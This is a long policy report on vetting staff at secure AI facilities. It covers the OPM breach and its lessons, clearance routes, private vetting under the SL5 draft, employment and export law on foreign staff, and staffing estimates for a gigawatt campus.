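The House Oversight Committee's *Timeline of Key Events* (2016) dates the first known intrusion to July 2012, though investigators found the evidence only in 2015. In March 2014 a federal cybersecurity team warned OPM that data was leaving its network. OPM chose to watch the intruder for a while to learn more, and during that time the intruder copied manuals and other documents about the systems that held the investigation files.

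On May 7, according to Krebs on Security (2016), another intruder logged in undetected with credentials from KeyPoint, a contractor that did background investigations for OPM. On May 27 OPM expelled the intruder it had been watching and believed the danger was over, but the intruder with the KeyPoint credentials still had access.

That person or group copied the investigation files in July and August 2014. In December they took 4.2 million personnel records from an Interior Department data center that stored them for OPM, and in late March 2015 they took fingerprints.

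OPM discovered the intrusion on April 15, 2015, after a contractor on its security team reported suspicious traffic. Press reports credited the discovery to CyTech, a company that had demonstrated a security product at OPM that month. The House Oversight Committee Democrats' *Evidence Obtained By Committee Debunks Claim That CyTech Was First to Discover* (2016) dates OPM's discovery to five or six days before the demonstration. OPM announced the loss of the investigation files on July 9, about a year after the copying began.

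### The missing protections

Esser (2015), in *Statement of Michael R. Esser*, described to Congress what OPM's auditors had found in the year of the theft:

- None of OPM's 47 major applications required a smart card to log in. The White House budget office had told agencies to require one on every system by the start of fiscal 2012.
- Eleven systems had no valid security authorization, the assessment that a system must pass before it may operate. Two of them belonged to the office that handled background investigations.
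- OPM had no accurate list of its servers and databases. Its scans for weaknesses missed some servers, and its main monitoring tool received data from only 80 percent of major systems.

The smart cards probably mattered most. OPM began requiring a second proof of identity for remote logins in early 2015, and the committee concluded that doing so earlier would have ended the intruder's access.

At a U.S. House of Representatives hearing in June 2015, OPM's director, Katherine Archuleta, admitted that the Social Security numbers were not encrypted and said some of the agency's systems were too old for encryption. But Federal News Network quoted Andy Ozment, a Homeland Security official, as saying encryption would not have protected this data. The intruder had a valid user's credentials, and the system decrypts data for its users.

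In November 2014 the auditors also recommended that Archuleta consider shutting down the unauthorized systems. She kept them running because OPM needed them for its other work, and later pointed out that the intruders were already inside when the auditors made the recommendation. The intruders had already taken the investigation files, but not the personnel records or the fingerprints. A shutdown might have saved some of those, but it would have interrupted federal hiring and investigations.

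### What the intruders took

OPM's *Cybersecurity Incidents* (2025) divides the 21.5 million into 19.7 million people who had applied for an investigation and 1.8 million others, mostly their spouses and partners. Some records included notes from investigators' interviews. The intruders also took the usernames and passwords that applicants had used to fill in their forms. OPM considers it highly likely that the theft affected anyone who went through an investigation from 2000 onward.

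During the inquiry, OPM (2015) raised the number of people whose fingerprints were stolen from 1.1 million to 5.6 million after finding archived records that nobody had analyzed. Federal experts thought at the time that criminals and spies could do little with fingerprints, but warned that this could change as technology advanced.

A person can change a stolen password in a minute. Nobody can change their fingerprints, their brother's address in Shanghai or the fact that they once had a gambling problem. ODNI's *Cyber Aware Case Study* quotes Joel Brenner, a former National Security Agency lawyer, who called the files a "gold mine for a foreign intelligence service". They help such a service in several ways:

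- Debts show who might take money.
- Relatives abroad show whom the service could threaten or reward.
- The names of friends and former colleagues make a false approach more convincing.
- Fingerprints can expose an officer who crosses a border under another name.

The breach could help identify CIA officers even though their files were not at OPM. The CIA ran its own background checks, so anyone who worked at an embassy as a supposed diplomat but did not appear in the State Department's records could attract suspicion. Krebs on Security relays a Washington Post report that the CIA withdrew officers from Beijing for this reason.

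The stolen files lose value slowly. A network technician who was 25 in 2014 is 37 now and may be running a shift. Debts from 2014 may be gone, but the technician's parents and college friends are the same. Software has also become much better at analyzing free text, so searching millions of interview notes for people with a particular weakness takes far less labor than it did in 2015.

### Who was to blame

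*The OPM Data Breach* (2016), a report by the Republican majority staff of the House Oversight Committee, called the breach preventable. It blamed OPM's leaders for ignoring years of warnings from their own auditors and accused them of misleading Congress and the public about the damage.

The Democratic minority disagreed. The House Oversight Committee Democrats' *Cummings Releases Staff Memo on Cyber Attacks Against OPM* (2016) stressed that the attackers had used a contractor's credentials and had also stolen data from private vetting companies, and that the government's security requirements for contractors were inadequate. The Democrats defended Donna Seymour, OPM's chief information officer, whose new tools had caught the intruders. Seymour had already resigned, and Archuleta had left in July 2015.

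These accounts conflict less than the two parties suggested. Seymour's tools found the intruders, but only after they had taken the files. One of them got in with KeyPoint's login, but OPM decided how much someone could reach with only a username and password. Esser believed OPM's long-standing failures had led to the breaches, though he could not tie the theft to any one failure.

The evidence about who stole the records points to China. Dark Reading's *OPM Breach Two Waves of Attacks Likely Connected Congressional Probe Concludes* reports the majority's finding that two groups, Axiom and Deep Panda, used similar malware, infrastructure and methods against OPM. Security researchers regard both as Chinese state groups. But China's state news agency reported in December 2015 that the theft was an ordinary crime with no government involvement.

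Much less is known about what the thieves did with the files. The CIA's reported withdrawal from Beijing was a precaution and does not show that China had identified anyone. In 2018 US prosecutors linked a loan fraud in Virginia to the OPM data, but later backed away from the claim. The lack of public cases is weak evidence that nobody used the files, since an intelligence service would hide its use of them and the US government might not disclose any case it discovered.

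A source in the intelligence community asked Krebs on Security whether intruders with such long access could have altered records as well as stolen them, for instance to give a clearance to one of their existing agents. Krebs had found no good answer by September 2016.

### Compensation and the move to the Pentagon

OPM shut down its online security form on June 29, 2015, after a review found a flaw in it, and began restoring it on July 23. During those weeks, agencies could not start most new investigations in the usual way.

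The government bought the victims three years of identity protection, then extended it to ten after Congress intervened. It notified applicants by mail, and Grand Forks Air Force Base's *OPM acts to protect federal workers, others from cyber threats* describes information they could pass on to the people listed on their forms. It was therefore largely up to applicants to warn their friends and relatives.

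Victims also sued. In 2022 a federal court approved a $63 million settlement, of which the government paid $60 million and KeyPoint's successor company paid $3 million. Only people with a financial loss could claim, usually for between $700 and $10,000. The total is about $3 for each person in the files, but it is a poor measure of the harm, because neither a court award nor credit monitoring can protect someone from a foreign intelligence officer who knows their family history.

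The government also took the work away from OPM in stages. In 2016 the president made the Defense Department responsible for the computer systems behind background investigations. In 2019 the department created DCSA, which took over the investigations, along with OPM's investigators and their remaining backlog.

### The replacement system

The new system, National Background Investigation Services (NBIS), is meant to handle the whole vetting process, from the applicant's form to the final decision and the automated checks that follow. The Defense Department first expected to finish it in 2019 but missed that date and several later ones, and DCSA paused the project in early 2024.

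DCSA then gave up on building everything from scratch. Czyz, who directs GAO's work on defense management, told Congress in February 2026 that the agency was moving its data to the cloud and rewriting the old systems' code. DCSA plans to finish by the end of September 2027 and to shut down the old infrastructure in the following fiscal year.

The cost has grown far beyond the original plan. The Cipher Brief's *A Background Check Logjam Is a National Security Problem* quotes David Cattler, then DCSA's director, describing NBIS in 2024 as a $700 million program. By Czyz's figures, the department spent $2.4 billion through fiscal 2024, about $1.1 billion of it on NBIS and the rest on keeping the old systems running. The department expects to spend another $2.2 billion through fiscal 2031, for a total of $4.6 billion.

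GAO judged the new cost estimate reliable but not the schedule. DCSA had not identified the critical path, the longest chain of dependent tasks, which determines the earliest possible finish. Without it, managers can't easily tell which late task will delay the whole project. DCSA also had not calculated the risk of delay. Its officials replied that they develop the software in small steps and that a fixed critical path would misrepresent the work. GAO has the stronger case, because between April 2025 and January 2026 the government postponed at least 46 percent of the reform milestones that depend on NBIS.

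In June 2024, GAO's *National Background Investigation Services* found that DCSA had neither fully planned cybersecurity for NBIS and the old systems nor fully implemented privacy controls. DCSA had used an obsolete version of the government's guidance to choose protections for the six systems GAO reviewed. In December 2025, GAO issued another report on the cybersecurity of these systems and, in its title, still called for action by the Defense Department.

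DCSA now owns the old systems, but they still run on OPM's network. Someone who applies for a clearance in 2026 may therefore have their records on the network from which intruders took the earlier files. OPM's defenses have improved since 2015, but a planner should not assume that the new system will protect a site's first few hundred applicants.

### What a staff list reveals

An isolated facility's staff list is sensitive even if it contains only names. An intelligence service that holds the OPM files has records on 21.5 million people and can't easily tell which of them matter today. With a list of the 300 people who have clearances at one site, it could look up everyone on the list whom the government had investigated before 2015, pick out those who had debts or whose relatives it could reach, and approach them.

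Lists of cleared personnel also exist outside the security office, in the badge system, shift rosters, escort schedule, training records and subcontractors' payrolls. Employees disclose the same information when they name their clearance and workplace in an online profile.

The vendor can't recover the records stolen from OPM, but it can reduce the risk of further exposure, starting by keeping less data. The government keeps the investigation file, so the vendor rarely needs more than a person's name, clearance level, agency approvals and the dates of upcoming updates. The security officer has to see the completed questionnaire to check it, but should not keep a copy once the government has made its decision. The OPM theft was worse because the agency's old systems held records going back to 1985.

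The remaining records should not be stored together under people's names. The security office can give each employee a number, file reports about debts or foreign contacts under that number, and keep the key that links numbers to names in another system with a different administrator. A thief would then have to break into both systems to match the reports to names. The shift planner needs to know that a technician is allowed to work on a certain agency's machines on Tuesday, but not that the technician reported a bankruptcy. Copies need the same protection as the originals, as OPM learned from the theft at the Interior Department's data center.

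The next measure is encryption, which protects the records on a stolen laptop, lost backup or discarded disk if the keys are stored elsewhere. But Ozment's point still applies, because an intruder who logs in as the security officer can read whatever the officer can.

The company therefore has to limit what any one login can do. Everyone with access, including contractors, should need a physical card or key as well as a password. The system should also cap how many files a user can open each day, log each one and alert someone to unusual activity. At 20 files a day, copying 21.5 million files would take almost 3,000 years, but copying those of a 300-person site would take only 15 days. A small site needs a much lower cap, or a second person's approval for each sensitive file. The log should also record every change, and someone should regularly compare the site's access list with the government's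 records to catch a clearance that nobody granted.

A site can also keep its shift rosters and access lists inside the isolated network. That makes them much harder to steal from outside, although staff could copy them. The security officer will still need an ordinary connection to deal with DCSA.

The company should assume that a foreign service already knows a good deal about its staff, and brief them accordingly. An approach may look like a job offer. In 2017 a recruiter for Chinese intelligence contacted Kevin Mallory, a former CIA officer with heavy debts, through LinkedIn. Mallory sold him classified information for $25,000 and was sentenced to 20 years in prison. No public evidence connects that approach to the OPM files, but the case shows how a service can use the kind of facts they contain, such as debts.

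A useful briefing describes such offers, warns that a stranger who can name someone's old roommate may not be the roommate's friend, and tells people whom to call. It should also explain that the government has usually already weighed whatever they admitted on their forms. A threat to reveal past drug use to the security office has little force if the office's investigators already recorded it. It may still work if the person's family doesn't know, which is one reason to make reporting easy and private.

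### Companies that build their own vetting files

All of these protections apply to a company that vets its own staff without government clearances, but holding less data becomes harder and more important. A vendor with cleared staff can leave the most damaging material with the government, while a company that runs its own investigations has to store interview notes, financial records and names of relatives itself, at least until it decides whether to trust the person.

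Private vetting firms have already lost vetting records. Federal News Network reported that a breach at KeyPoint affected 48,000 federal employees, and that hackers also broke into its competitor USIS. Background investigations were both firms' main business, so a company that does them as a secondary activity has no obvious reason to expect to protect its records better.

Such a company can, however, decide what to ask, and leave out questions whose answers would not change its decision. After the decision and any appeal, it can delete most of the raw material and keep a short record of the outcome, the reasons and the date of the next review. If it hires an outside firm to investigate, the contract should require the firm to use the same login rules, delete its own copies by a fixed date and report any breach at once. The files will also name relatives and friends who never applied for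 a job there, and the company should decide in advance how it would warn them of a breach.

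## Vetting staff at AI facilities that hold no classified information

An AI developer can't get clearances for its staff just because its model is valuable. According to *The Personnel Vetting Process*, a RAND guide for applicants by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, a person can get a clearance only if their official duties require classified information and a government agency sponsors them. A technician who replaces parts in a commercial training cluster meets neither condition, even if a foreign government wants the model's weights.

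The developer can't make its weights classified by declaring them secret. Under Executive Order 13526, officials may classify only information that the government owns or controls, or that is produced by or for the government. Weights that a company trains with its own money for its own customers don't normally qualify. The developer can instead look for a classified contract, build on Energy Department land, or vet its own staff, with or without government help.

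### A classified contract

An agency that wants a developer to train or run a model on intelligence data can sponsor the developer for a facility clearance. The developer can then request clearances for the people who need them for that contract. If it has large foreign investors, it may have to limit their influence before it can get the facility clearance.

The developer can get these clearances only for staff who work on the classified contract. If that work runs in one hall, the developer can clear that hall's technicians, but the rule against stockpiling clearances stops it from clearing the crews of its commercial halls. To clear the staff of a whole campus, it would have to run classified work throughout the campus. Non-citizen researchers would then need an escort everywhere on campus and could not use the classified systems at all. The first newly cleared technicians would start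 eight months to a year after the company requested their clearances, in addition to the time it takes to win the contract.

Even a small contract can be useful, because an agency that clears a handful of the developer's security staff can brief them on classified threats to the company.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a June directive on AI in national security, could lead to much larger contracts. It gave officials 90 days to draw up a roadmap for computing resources, including new AI facilities with "appropriate high security requirements". A company that ran one of these facilities would have a sponsor and probably a need for classified access. But the plan depends on funding from Congress, and the memorandum does not guarantee that developers could train commercial models there.

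### Energy Department land

The Energy Department grants its own clearances, Q and L, partly to protect nuclear weapons data. In July 2025 it chose four of its sites, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee, for private AI data centers. A developer might hope that building on one of these sites would make its staff eligible for these clearances.

A facility's location at a Department of Energy site does not by itself justify clearing its staff. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California belongs to the department, but its *Requirements and Policies Manual* describes an unclassified site where only "a limited number of staff" need clearances for their particular work. According to a Department of Energy security briefing, people also don't need a clearance for controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive material below the classified levels. Putting that label on a site's documents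 would therefore not justify clearing its technicians.

Contractors also need a facility clearance for classified work. The *Site Compliance Plan* (2023) of SLAC, a physics laboratory that Stanford University runs for the department, has a provision on clearance requests for managers and other employees while a facility clearance is pending. A tenant that rents land and does no work for the department would probably never reach that stage.

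For a tenant that does classified work for the department, this route might be faster than an ordinary defense contract. DCSA does most investigations, but according to Walsh and colleagues, the sponsoring agency adjudicates the cases. The tenant's cases might then avoid DCSA's adjudication queue, where industry cases spend an average of 126 days. If the department's adjudicators took 40 days, the government-wide average in mid-2025, a Top Secret clearance would take about 157 days instead of 243. This estimate is rough because the 40-day figure comes from a different period and may not match the department's own adjudication times.

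The Department of Energy also has policies on temporary eligibility and on accepting other agencies' investigations, so people with existing clearances may be able to start sooner.

### Private vetting under the SL5 draft

A developer without a sponsor has to vet its own people, and the largest ones already do. Constantin reports that Anthropic told the Financial Times it has strict personnel vetting and insider-risk monitoring. In the filing for its stock market listing, the company wrote that people using false identities had applied for jobs, and warned that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure staff after they join. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other staff can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

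The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft by Thiergart and colleagues dated March 2026, sets out a private clearance system with five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, each more demanding than the last. Everyone fills in a "Private SF-86", a questionnaire modeled on the government's form, and the company checks the answers against sources that private firms can lawfully use.

| Level | Additional checks | Additional obligations |
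|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Periodic criminal checks and account audits | Nondisclosure agreement; consent to monitoring |
| SenL-3 | Closer monitoring | Reporting foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Interviews with the person and with references | Notice of travel; accepting that sensitive actions need two people |
| SenL-5 | Intensive monitoring of work on the most restricted systems | Special rules for handling weights; restrictions after leaving the company |

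The company repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. It may give people provisional access during vetting if it adds other safeguards.

SenL-5 is meant for the custodians of the model weights, at least one of whom must take part in any operation on the weights, but in practice far more people would need it. Only SenL-5 holders may enter a "Red Zone" unescorted. Everyone else, including SenL-4 holders, needs a SenL-5 escort at all times. All of the isolated network's hardware, and every place where people use the network, must be in a Red Zone. A technician who replaces power supplies in the server hall would therefore need SenL-5 to work unescorted, and so would a researcher at a terminal in a San Francisco office.

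A developer could reduce the number of SenL-5 posts by putting the generators and chillers outside the Red Zone, so that the people who maintain them don't need to enter it. The draft still lists the isolation of shared power and cooling as an open question, so the designers would have to work out how to do it safely.

The draft adapts ICD 705, the SCIF standard, for the buildings. It replaces classified information with "SL5-protected information", government clearances with SenL-5, and the government's accrediting official with the company's chief security officer or site security manager. The last change is the weakest, because an officer whose employer has billions of dollars of idle chips will be under pressure to approve the building. The task force itself asks whether self-certification provides meaningful assurance. A developer could at least have an outside assessor inspect the site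 and report to the board.

### Whether private vetting is enough

The task force's open question about private vetting is hard to settle because the task force assumes an adversary that can mount an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Such an adversary can supply a false applicant with convincing references, or recruit an honest employee years after the interviews.

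Private investigators also lack much of the government's information. They can call a university to verify a degree, but they can't search intelligence files to see whether an applicant has met a known foreign recruiter. The draft partly makes up for this by requiring two authorized people in every Red Zone, so that a spy would have to deceive or recruit a colleague.

The task force suggests that developers may need classified contracts, information-sharing arrangements or a new law to get government help. The Atomic Energy Act is a precedent for such a law. It requires nuclear power companies to send the government the fingerprints of workers with unescorted access for an FBI criminal records check, although most of those workers hold no clearance. Congress could require the same check at AI facilities without making the weights classified. This would improve criminal checks, but would not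 reveal foreign intelligence contacts that never led to an arrest.

Private vetting is probably the fastest option. Suppose a site vets 300 people and holds five interviews for each, one with the person and four with references. If each investigator completes three interviews a day, ten investigators need 50 working days, or ten weeks. Unreachable references and records from abroad would add time.

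### Legal limits on private checks

US employment law restricts what a private employer can copy from the government's vetting process. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act bars most private employers from requiring or requesting a polygraph test from applicants. Its exceptions include government tests of some defense and intelligence contractors' staff, but these don't apply to a developer without such a contract. California also generally forbids employers from considering an arrest that did not lead to a conviction, while a government adjudicator can weigh the conduct behind it.

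The Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA) is the California law that has most concerned security specialists. According to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, the act applies when an employer uses an outside investigator's report on a person. The employer must tell the person in writing what the inquiry will cover, get their written permission, and let them ask for a copy of what the investigator wrote.

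These requirements can prevent checks for foreign influence, Tom Lyons told the Senate Judiciary Committee. Lyons is from the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage and has no party affiliation, and argued that a counterintelligence assessment "is not something that should be shared with the employment candidate". An agent who reads the assessment learns what the investigators know and can adjust the cover story.

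For most checks, though, the right to a copy is useful because it lets applicants correct mistakes, such as an investigator confusing them with someone else. Official cases against clearance holders sometimes contain errors, and private reports may well too. The conflict arises over a small part of the file, such as a suspected link to a foreign service.

Just Security suggests two remedies. Congress could override the procedural parts of ICRAA and similar laws for defined sensitive AI roles and leave the rest in force. Or the government could keep the sensitive information to itself and give the company only a recommendation on access.

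Monitoring staff after hiring raises similar problems. Thiergart and colleagues list its feasibility in California and Illinois as an open question. Illinois requires written consent before a company collects fingerprints or face scans, which a secure entrance might use. A developer that can choose its location should compare state laws before it buys land.

### Government help under NSPM-11

NSPM-11 gave the Defense and Energy departments, the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Agency 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to protect advanced AI. The help it lists includes "assisting with personnel vetting", sharing threat intelligence and improving data center security.

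The memorandum does not define the help with vetting. It says the partnerships "may include" such help, so an agency could form a partnership without vetting anyone. It also creates no legal right that a company could enforce. Crowell & Moring, a law firm, describes the whole effort as voluntary.

The 120 days ended in early October. Public accounts don't make clear whether any agency has begun to vet AI company staff. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that a new process between the government and AI companies was still largely confidential. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement in September on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Those measures could cover personnel, but they are not government checks on individual employees. Agencies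 might also have begun helping with vetting in secret, since they have reasons not to announce it.

There is some pressure for more help. In July, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*).

The simplest form of help would be a name check. With an employee's consent, the company would send identifying details to an agency, which would search its files and recommend for or against access. The check could draw on information that no private investigator has. It would also raise a fairness problem, because an employee could lose their position over information that neither they nor the company can see. A vetting partnership would need some equivalent of the right to contest a revoked clearance, such as a review by an official who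 was not involved in the first decision.

A name check would not be a clearance and would not allow anyone to see classified information. A developer that expects to need clearances later should pursue a contract at the same time.

| Route | What it requires | Who is excluded | Likely speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified contract | A sponsor, a facility clearance and work that needs classified information | Non-citizens, with rare exceptions; staff the contract doesn't need | Eight months to a year per new hire |
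| Energy Department site | The same, through work for the department | The same | Perhaps five months at best |
| Private vetting | Investigators and compliance with employment law | Whoever fails the company's lawful criteria | About ten weeks for 300 people in the example |
| Private vetting with government help | A willing agency and the employee's consent | Not yet defined | Unknown |

### Foreign staff and the June 2026 letter

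Foreign researchers are a large part of the AI workforce. Just Security cites an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that roughly 70 percent of leading US-based AI researchers in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. A citizens-only rule would exclude a smaller share, because the figure includes naturalized citizens and Americans who studied abroad. That share is hard to estimate because AI companies don't publish the citizenship of their staff.

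A letter the Commerce Department sent Anthropic on June 12, 2026, shows the risk to these employees. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the company needed a license to give any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not screen its users by nationality, so it shut off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for everyone. Fortune (2026) reported that its less powerful models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

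The department acted under its "is-informed" authority, which lets it impose a license requirement by writing to a particular company. It often uses such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. The order could cover staff inside the United States because the "deemed export" rule treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign person there as an export to that person's country. Just Security called the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026) reported that Anthropic said the government had not given it specific details of the security concern.

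Accounts differ on whether the order covered permanent residents and refugees. Export rules normally treat both groups like citizens, so an order about "foreign persons" would exclude them. Anthropic's description, "any foreign national", and Fortune's, "non-citizen employees", would include them. The government doesn't normally publish these letters, so outsiders can't easily check whom the order covered.

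The department lifted the controls on June 30 after two weeks of negotiation. The decision covered only those two models, and the government could issue a similar order about another company's next model. Just Security also cites a report by The Information that officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees from frontier models, and that industry objections kept the idea out of a June executive order.

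### The case for citizens only

A citizens-only rule is easy to apply because checking a passport takes a minute, while judging someone's foreign ties takes interviews and the judgment can be mistaken. Investigators can also check the background of someone who has lived in Ohio far more thoroughly than that of someone who has lived in Chengdu, where the local authorities may be the adversary. Thiergart and colleagues have not yet worked out what screening would be equivalent for people who are not US citizens.

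Foreign governments also have more power over their own citizens. China's National Intelligence Law requires citizens to support state intelligence work, and the state can cancel their passports or threaten their relatives. A crew with no foreign citizens would also have kept its access to a model under an order limited to foreign persons, provided the company could separate the crew from other users.

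Edward Snowden, Jack Teixeira and Kevin Mallory were all US citizens, so citizenship doesn't guarantee that someone with access will keep secrets. But their cases can't tell us whether foreigners are equally safe, because the government gives almost no foreigners the same access and there is no comparable group to judge by.

A developer with no classified contract also probably can't legally adopt a citizens-only rule just because it seems prudent. The Immigration and Nationality Act generally bars employers from preferring citizens over refugees, people granted asylum and most recent permanent residents, unless a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires the preference. The act does not give people on temporary work visas the same protection, although other laws still forbid discrimination by national origin.

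### The case for access and conduct

Just Security's article argues for judging people by what they could reach and how they have behaved. Companies in the defense and semiconductor industries already manage foreign staff with technology control plans, which set out who may use controlled technology and under what conditions. The article proposes three grades of vetting for AI companies:

- Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and of government lists of restricted people.
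- Those who query unreleased models or test them for weapons or hacking abilities would get a review of their ties to certain countries.
- The few who could copy the weights or disable a model's safeguards would face the most rigorous scrutiny, with a detailed questionnaire and continuous vetting.

The middle grade uses a test from the arms export rules, which covers "substantive contacts" such as regular travel to certain countries or continuing business there. For Chinese researchers, this test may be closer to a nationality rule than it sounds. Someone who visits their parents in Shanghai every year has both regular travel and continuing contact with Chinese nationals. Reviewers would have to distinguish ordinary family ties from a relationship that a foreign intelligence service could exploit, which is the kind of judgment a private company is least equipped to make alone.

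Export law would still exclude some people from some tasks. The government decides license applications one person at a time, and an employee must stay away from the controlled work while an application is pending. The government's policy is to deny licenses to share technical data on weapons with Chinese nationals. A developer might therefore have to keep Chinese nationals out of tests that try to extract weapons information from a model, while letting them do other research.

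The main argument for this approach is the harm of losing researchers. Just Security cites MacroPolo's talent tracker, in which 38 percent of authors at leading AI conferences had done their undergraduate degrees in China, up from 29 percent five years earlier. China actively recruits such people, so excluding them from US companies would prevent some thefts of secrets but could also send their expertise to Chinese companies.

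For researchers, access and conduct are the better basis for vetting, if the company also limits what each person can do. The SL5 draft keeps the weights in enclaves where nobody can write code interactively and only tested, signed code runs, so a researcher could run experiments without being able to copy the model. But its Red Zone rule would still require SenL-5 or an escort for that researcher, even one who only submits experiments from a terminal. Just Security's grades would probably put the same person in the middle group. A developer that wants to keep a large international research staff would have to relax the Red Zone rule for such terminals or vet everyone at the highest level.

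### Site technicians

The 70 percent figure covers leading researchers and does not apply to the people who maintain the site. Data center operators hire electricians, cooling mechanics and hardware technicians mostly from the US labor market, and a developer has no comparable reason to recruit them worldwide. Limiting these posts to citizens would therefore exclude a much smaller share of the talent than limiting research posts would, though there could still be too few citizens with the right skills.

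The security case for strict vetting is also stronger for some of these posts. A developer can log every question a researcher puts to a model and block the answer, but it has more trouble controlling what a technician does inside a rack. The citizenship law applies to technicians too, however, so without a government requirement the developer would have to rely on thorough checks of each person, two-person work and escorts.

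Export controls can also apply to technicians. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, warns that the deemed-export rule can apply when foreign employees or contractors use a controlled model indirectly, through internal tools. If technicians diagnose faults with an assistant that runs on the restricted model, an order like the June letter could end a foreign engineer's access mid-repair. The site should therefore record which workers count as foreign persons under the export rules and which models each tool uses. It could then cut off only the people an order covers and keep written repair procedures ready for them.

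## How many people a gigawatt AI cluster needs

A one-gigawatt campus that follows the rules for a Top Secret region would need about 740 permanent staff, with a plausible range of 320 to 1,710. Operators don't publish headcounts for classified sites, so this estimate combines job figures from ordinary data centers, failure rates from AI training runs, and assumptions that a planner can replace with better ones. It leaves out construction crews, which number in the thousands, and AI researchers, who may work elsewhere.

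### A model campus

One gigawatt here means all the power the site draws. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) puts this total at about 1.3 times what the computing equipment draws, which leaves about 770 megawatts for computing. That is enough for 500,000 AI processors if each draws roughly 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the power for the network and storage. Newer processors draw more power, so a site would hold fewer of them.

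Oracle's campus for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, is close to this size. Epoch AI listed 824 megawatts of computing power there in July 2026, which implies a total of about 1.07 gigawatts. An Oracle fact sheet (2025) describes eight buildings, the same number as in the model campus, with up to 4 million square feet of floor space.

### Reported job figures

Published figures for permanent data-center staff vary enormously, partly because they include different groups of workers. Employment is "the single most misused data-center statistic", according to a brief from George Mason University (2026).

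The lowest staffing figure comes from Abilene, where city documents seen by Bloomberg News (2025) require the project to create at least 57 full-time jobs at an average wage of $57,600. According to Quartz, the developer Lancium accepted this minimum in return for a limit on its taxable property value. A developer has good reason to promise as few jobs as the city will accept, so 57 is a poor guide to how many people the site needs. The city's development corporation expected 100 "high-skilled" jobs from the first phase alone, which was to draw 200 megawatts.

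Oracle's figures are much higher. In the Oracle blog post *AI Data Centers Create Local Jobs*, Pitcock (2026) promises "typically more than a thousand per site" as operations grow. In its fact sheet, Oracle forecasts nearly 1,700 on-site jobs across Abilene and a planned 600-megawatt expansion nearby, more than 1,600 in Shackelford County, Texas, and more than 1,500 in Doña Ana County, New Mexico. These are forecasts from a company that wants local support, and Oracle doesn't break them down by trade. Two of the sites will generate their own electricity from gas, so some of the jobs may be in power plants.

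The Abilene forecast is already out of date. According to Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion*, Microsoft acquired the expansion site, so Oracle will not fill all 1,700 jobs itself.

Meta expects to keep about 500 permanent workers at its Louisiana campus, Quartz reports. Epoch AI expects the campus to have the computing power of 5 million H100s, an Nvidia processor introduced in 2022. That would take almost three gigawatts in total at the efficiency Epoch AI projects for Microsoft's Abilene site. Meta would therefore have about 170 workers per gigawatt, unless the 500 jobs cover only the first phase.

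JLARC, the Virginia legislature's audit commission, gives the most useful ratio. Industry representatives told it that a typical 250,000-square-foot data center may have about 50 full-time workers, about half of them contractors. Converting this to a gigawatt gives two very different answers:

- By power, the answer is 3,400 people. The Virginia Association of Counties, VACo, puts the state's demand at 5 gigawatts for about 340 buildings, or roughly 15 megawatts each, so a gigawatt fills 68 buildings.
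- By floor area, the answer is about 750 people. Abilene's 4 million square feet equal 16 typical buildings, which would have 800 workers for 1.07 gigawatts.

For an AI campus, it is better to estimate staff from floor area than from power. The work of guards, cleaners and many technicians depends on the size of the building, and an AI hall uses far more power in the same space than a conventional one. But dense racks also need more cooling equipment and more repairs, so floor area may understate the number of technicians needed.

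Another part of the spread comes from whether contractors are counted. The Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026) gives 9,395 jobs at companies that used the state's tax exemption in fiscal 2025. At 50 workers each, 340 buildings would have 17,000 workers. The two figures cover different sets of data centers, but the gap is about what one would expect if most companies reported only their own employees. Someone planning an isolated facility has to count both employees and contractors.

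| Reported figure | Who it counts | People per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| 57 at Abilene | Legal minimum | 50 |
| 500 at Meta's Louisiana campus | Permanent workers | 170 |
| 100 for Abilene's first 200 megawatts | "High-skilled" jobs | 500 |
| 50 per Virginia building, by floor area | Employees and contractors | 750 |
| Nearly 1,700 at Abilene and its expansion | Oracle's forecast of on-site jobs | 1,000 |
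| 50 per Virginia building, by power | Employees and contractors | 3,400 |

An industry ratio of 25 to 40 operators per 100 megawatts would give 250 to 400 people per gigawatt, but its origin is unclear and it may leave out guards and contractors.

Some job totals aren't counts of permanent staff. In its fact sheet, Oracle also promises more than 25,000 on-site jobs for 5.5 gigawatts, or about 4,500 per gigawatt, most of which must be in construction. The US Chamber of Commerce's figure of 157 continuing jobs per data center includes jobs at suppliers and outside service firms, according to Paul Jones's post for the hiring software company Classet, *How Many Jobs Does a Data Center Create?* (2026).

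### Posts that someone must always fill

The alternative is to estimate headcount from the hours that must be covered. A week has 168 hours, so staffing one post around the clock takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, or about 5 after allowing for holidays, illness and training. Paul Jones cites similar advice from the Uptime Institute, which sets data center standards, that keeping two operators on site takes 10 to 12 people once turnover is included.

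If five people cover 24 hours, each of them supplies an average of 4.8 hours per calendar day. Two formulas then cover most of the campus:

staff for fixed posts = posts × 5

staff for repairs = repairs per day × hours per repair ÷ 4.8

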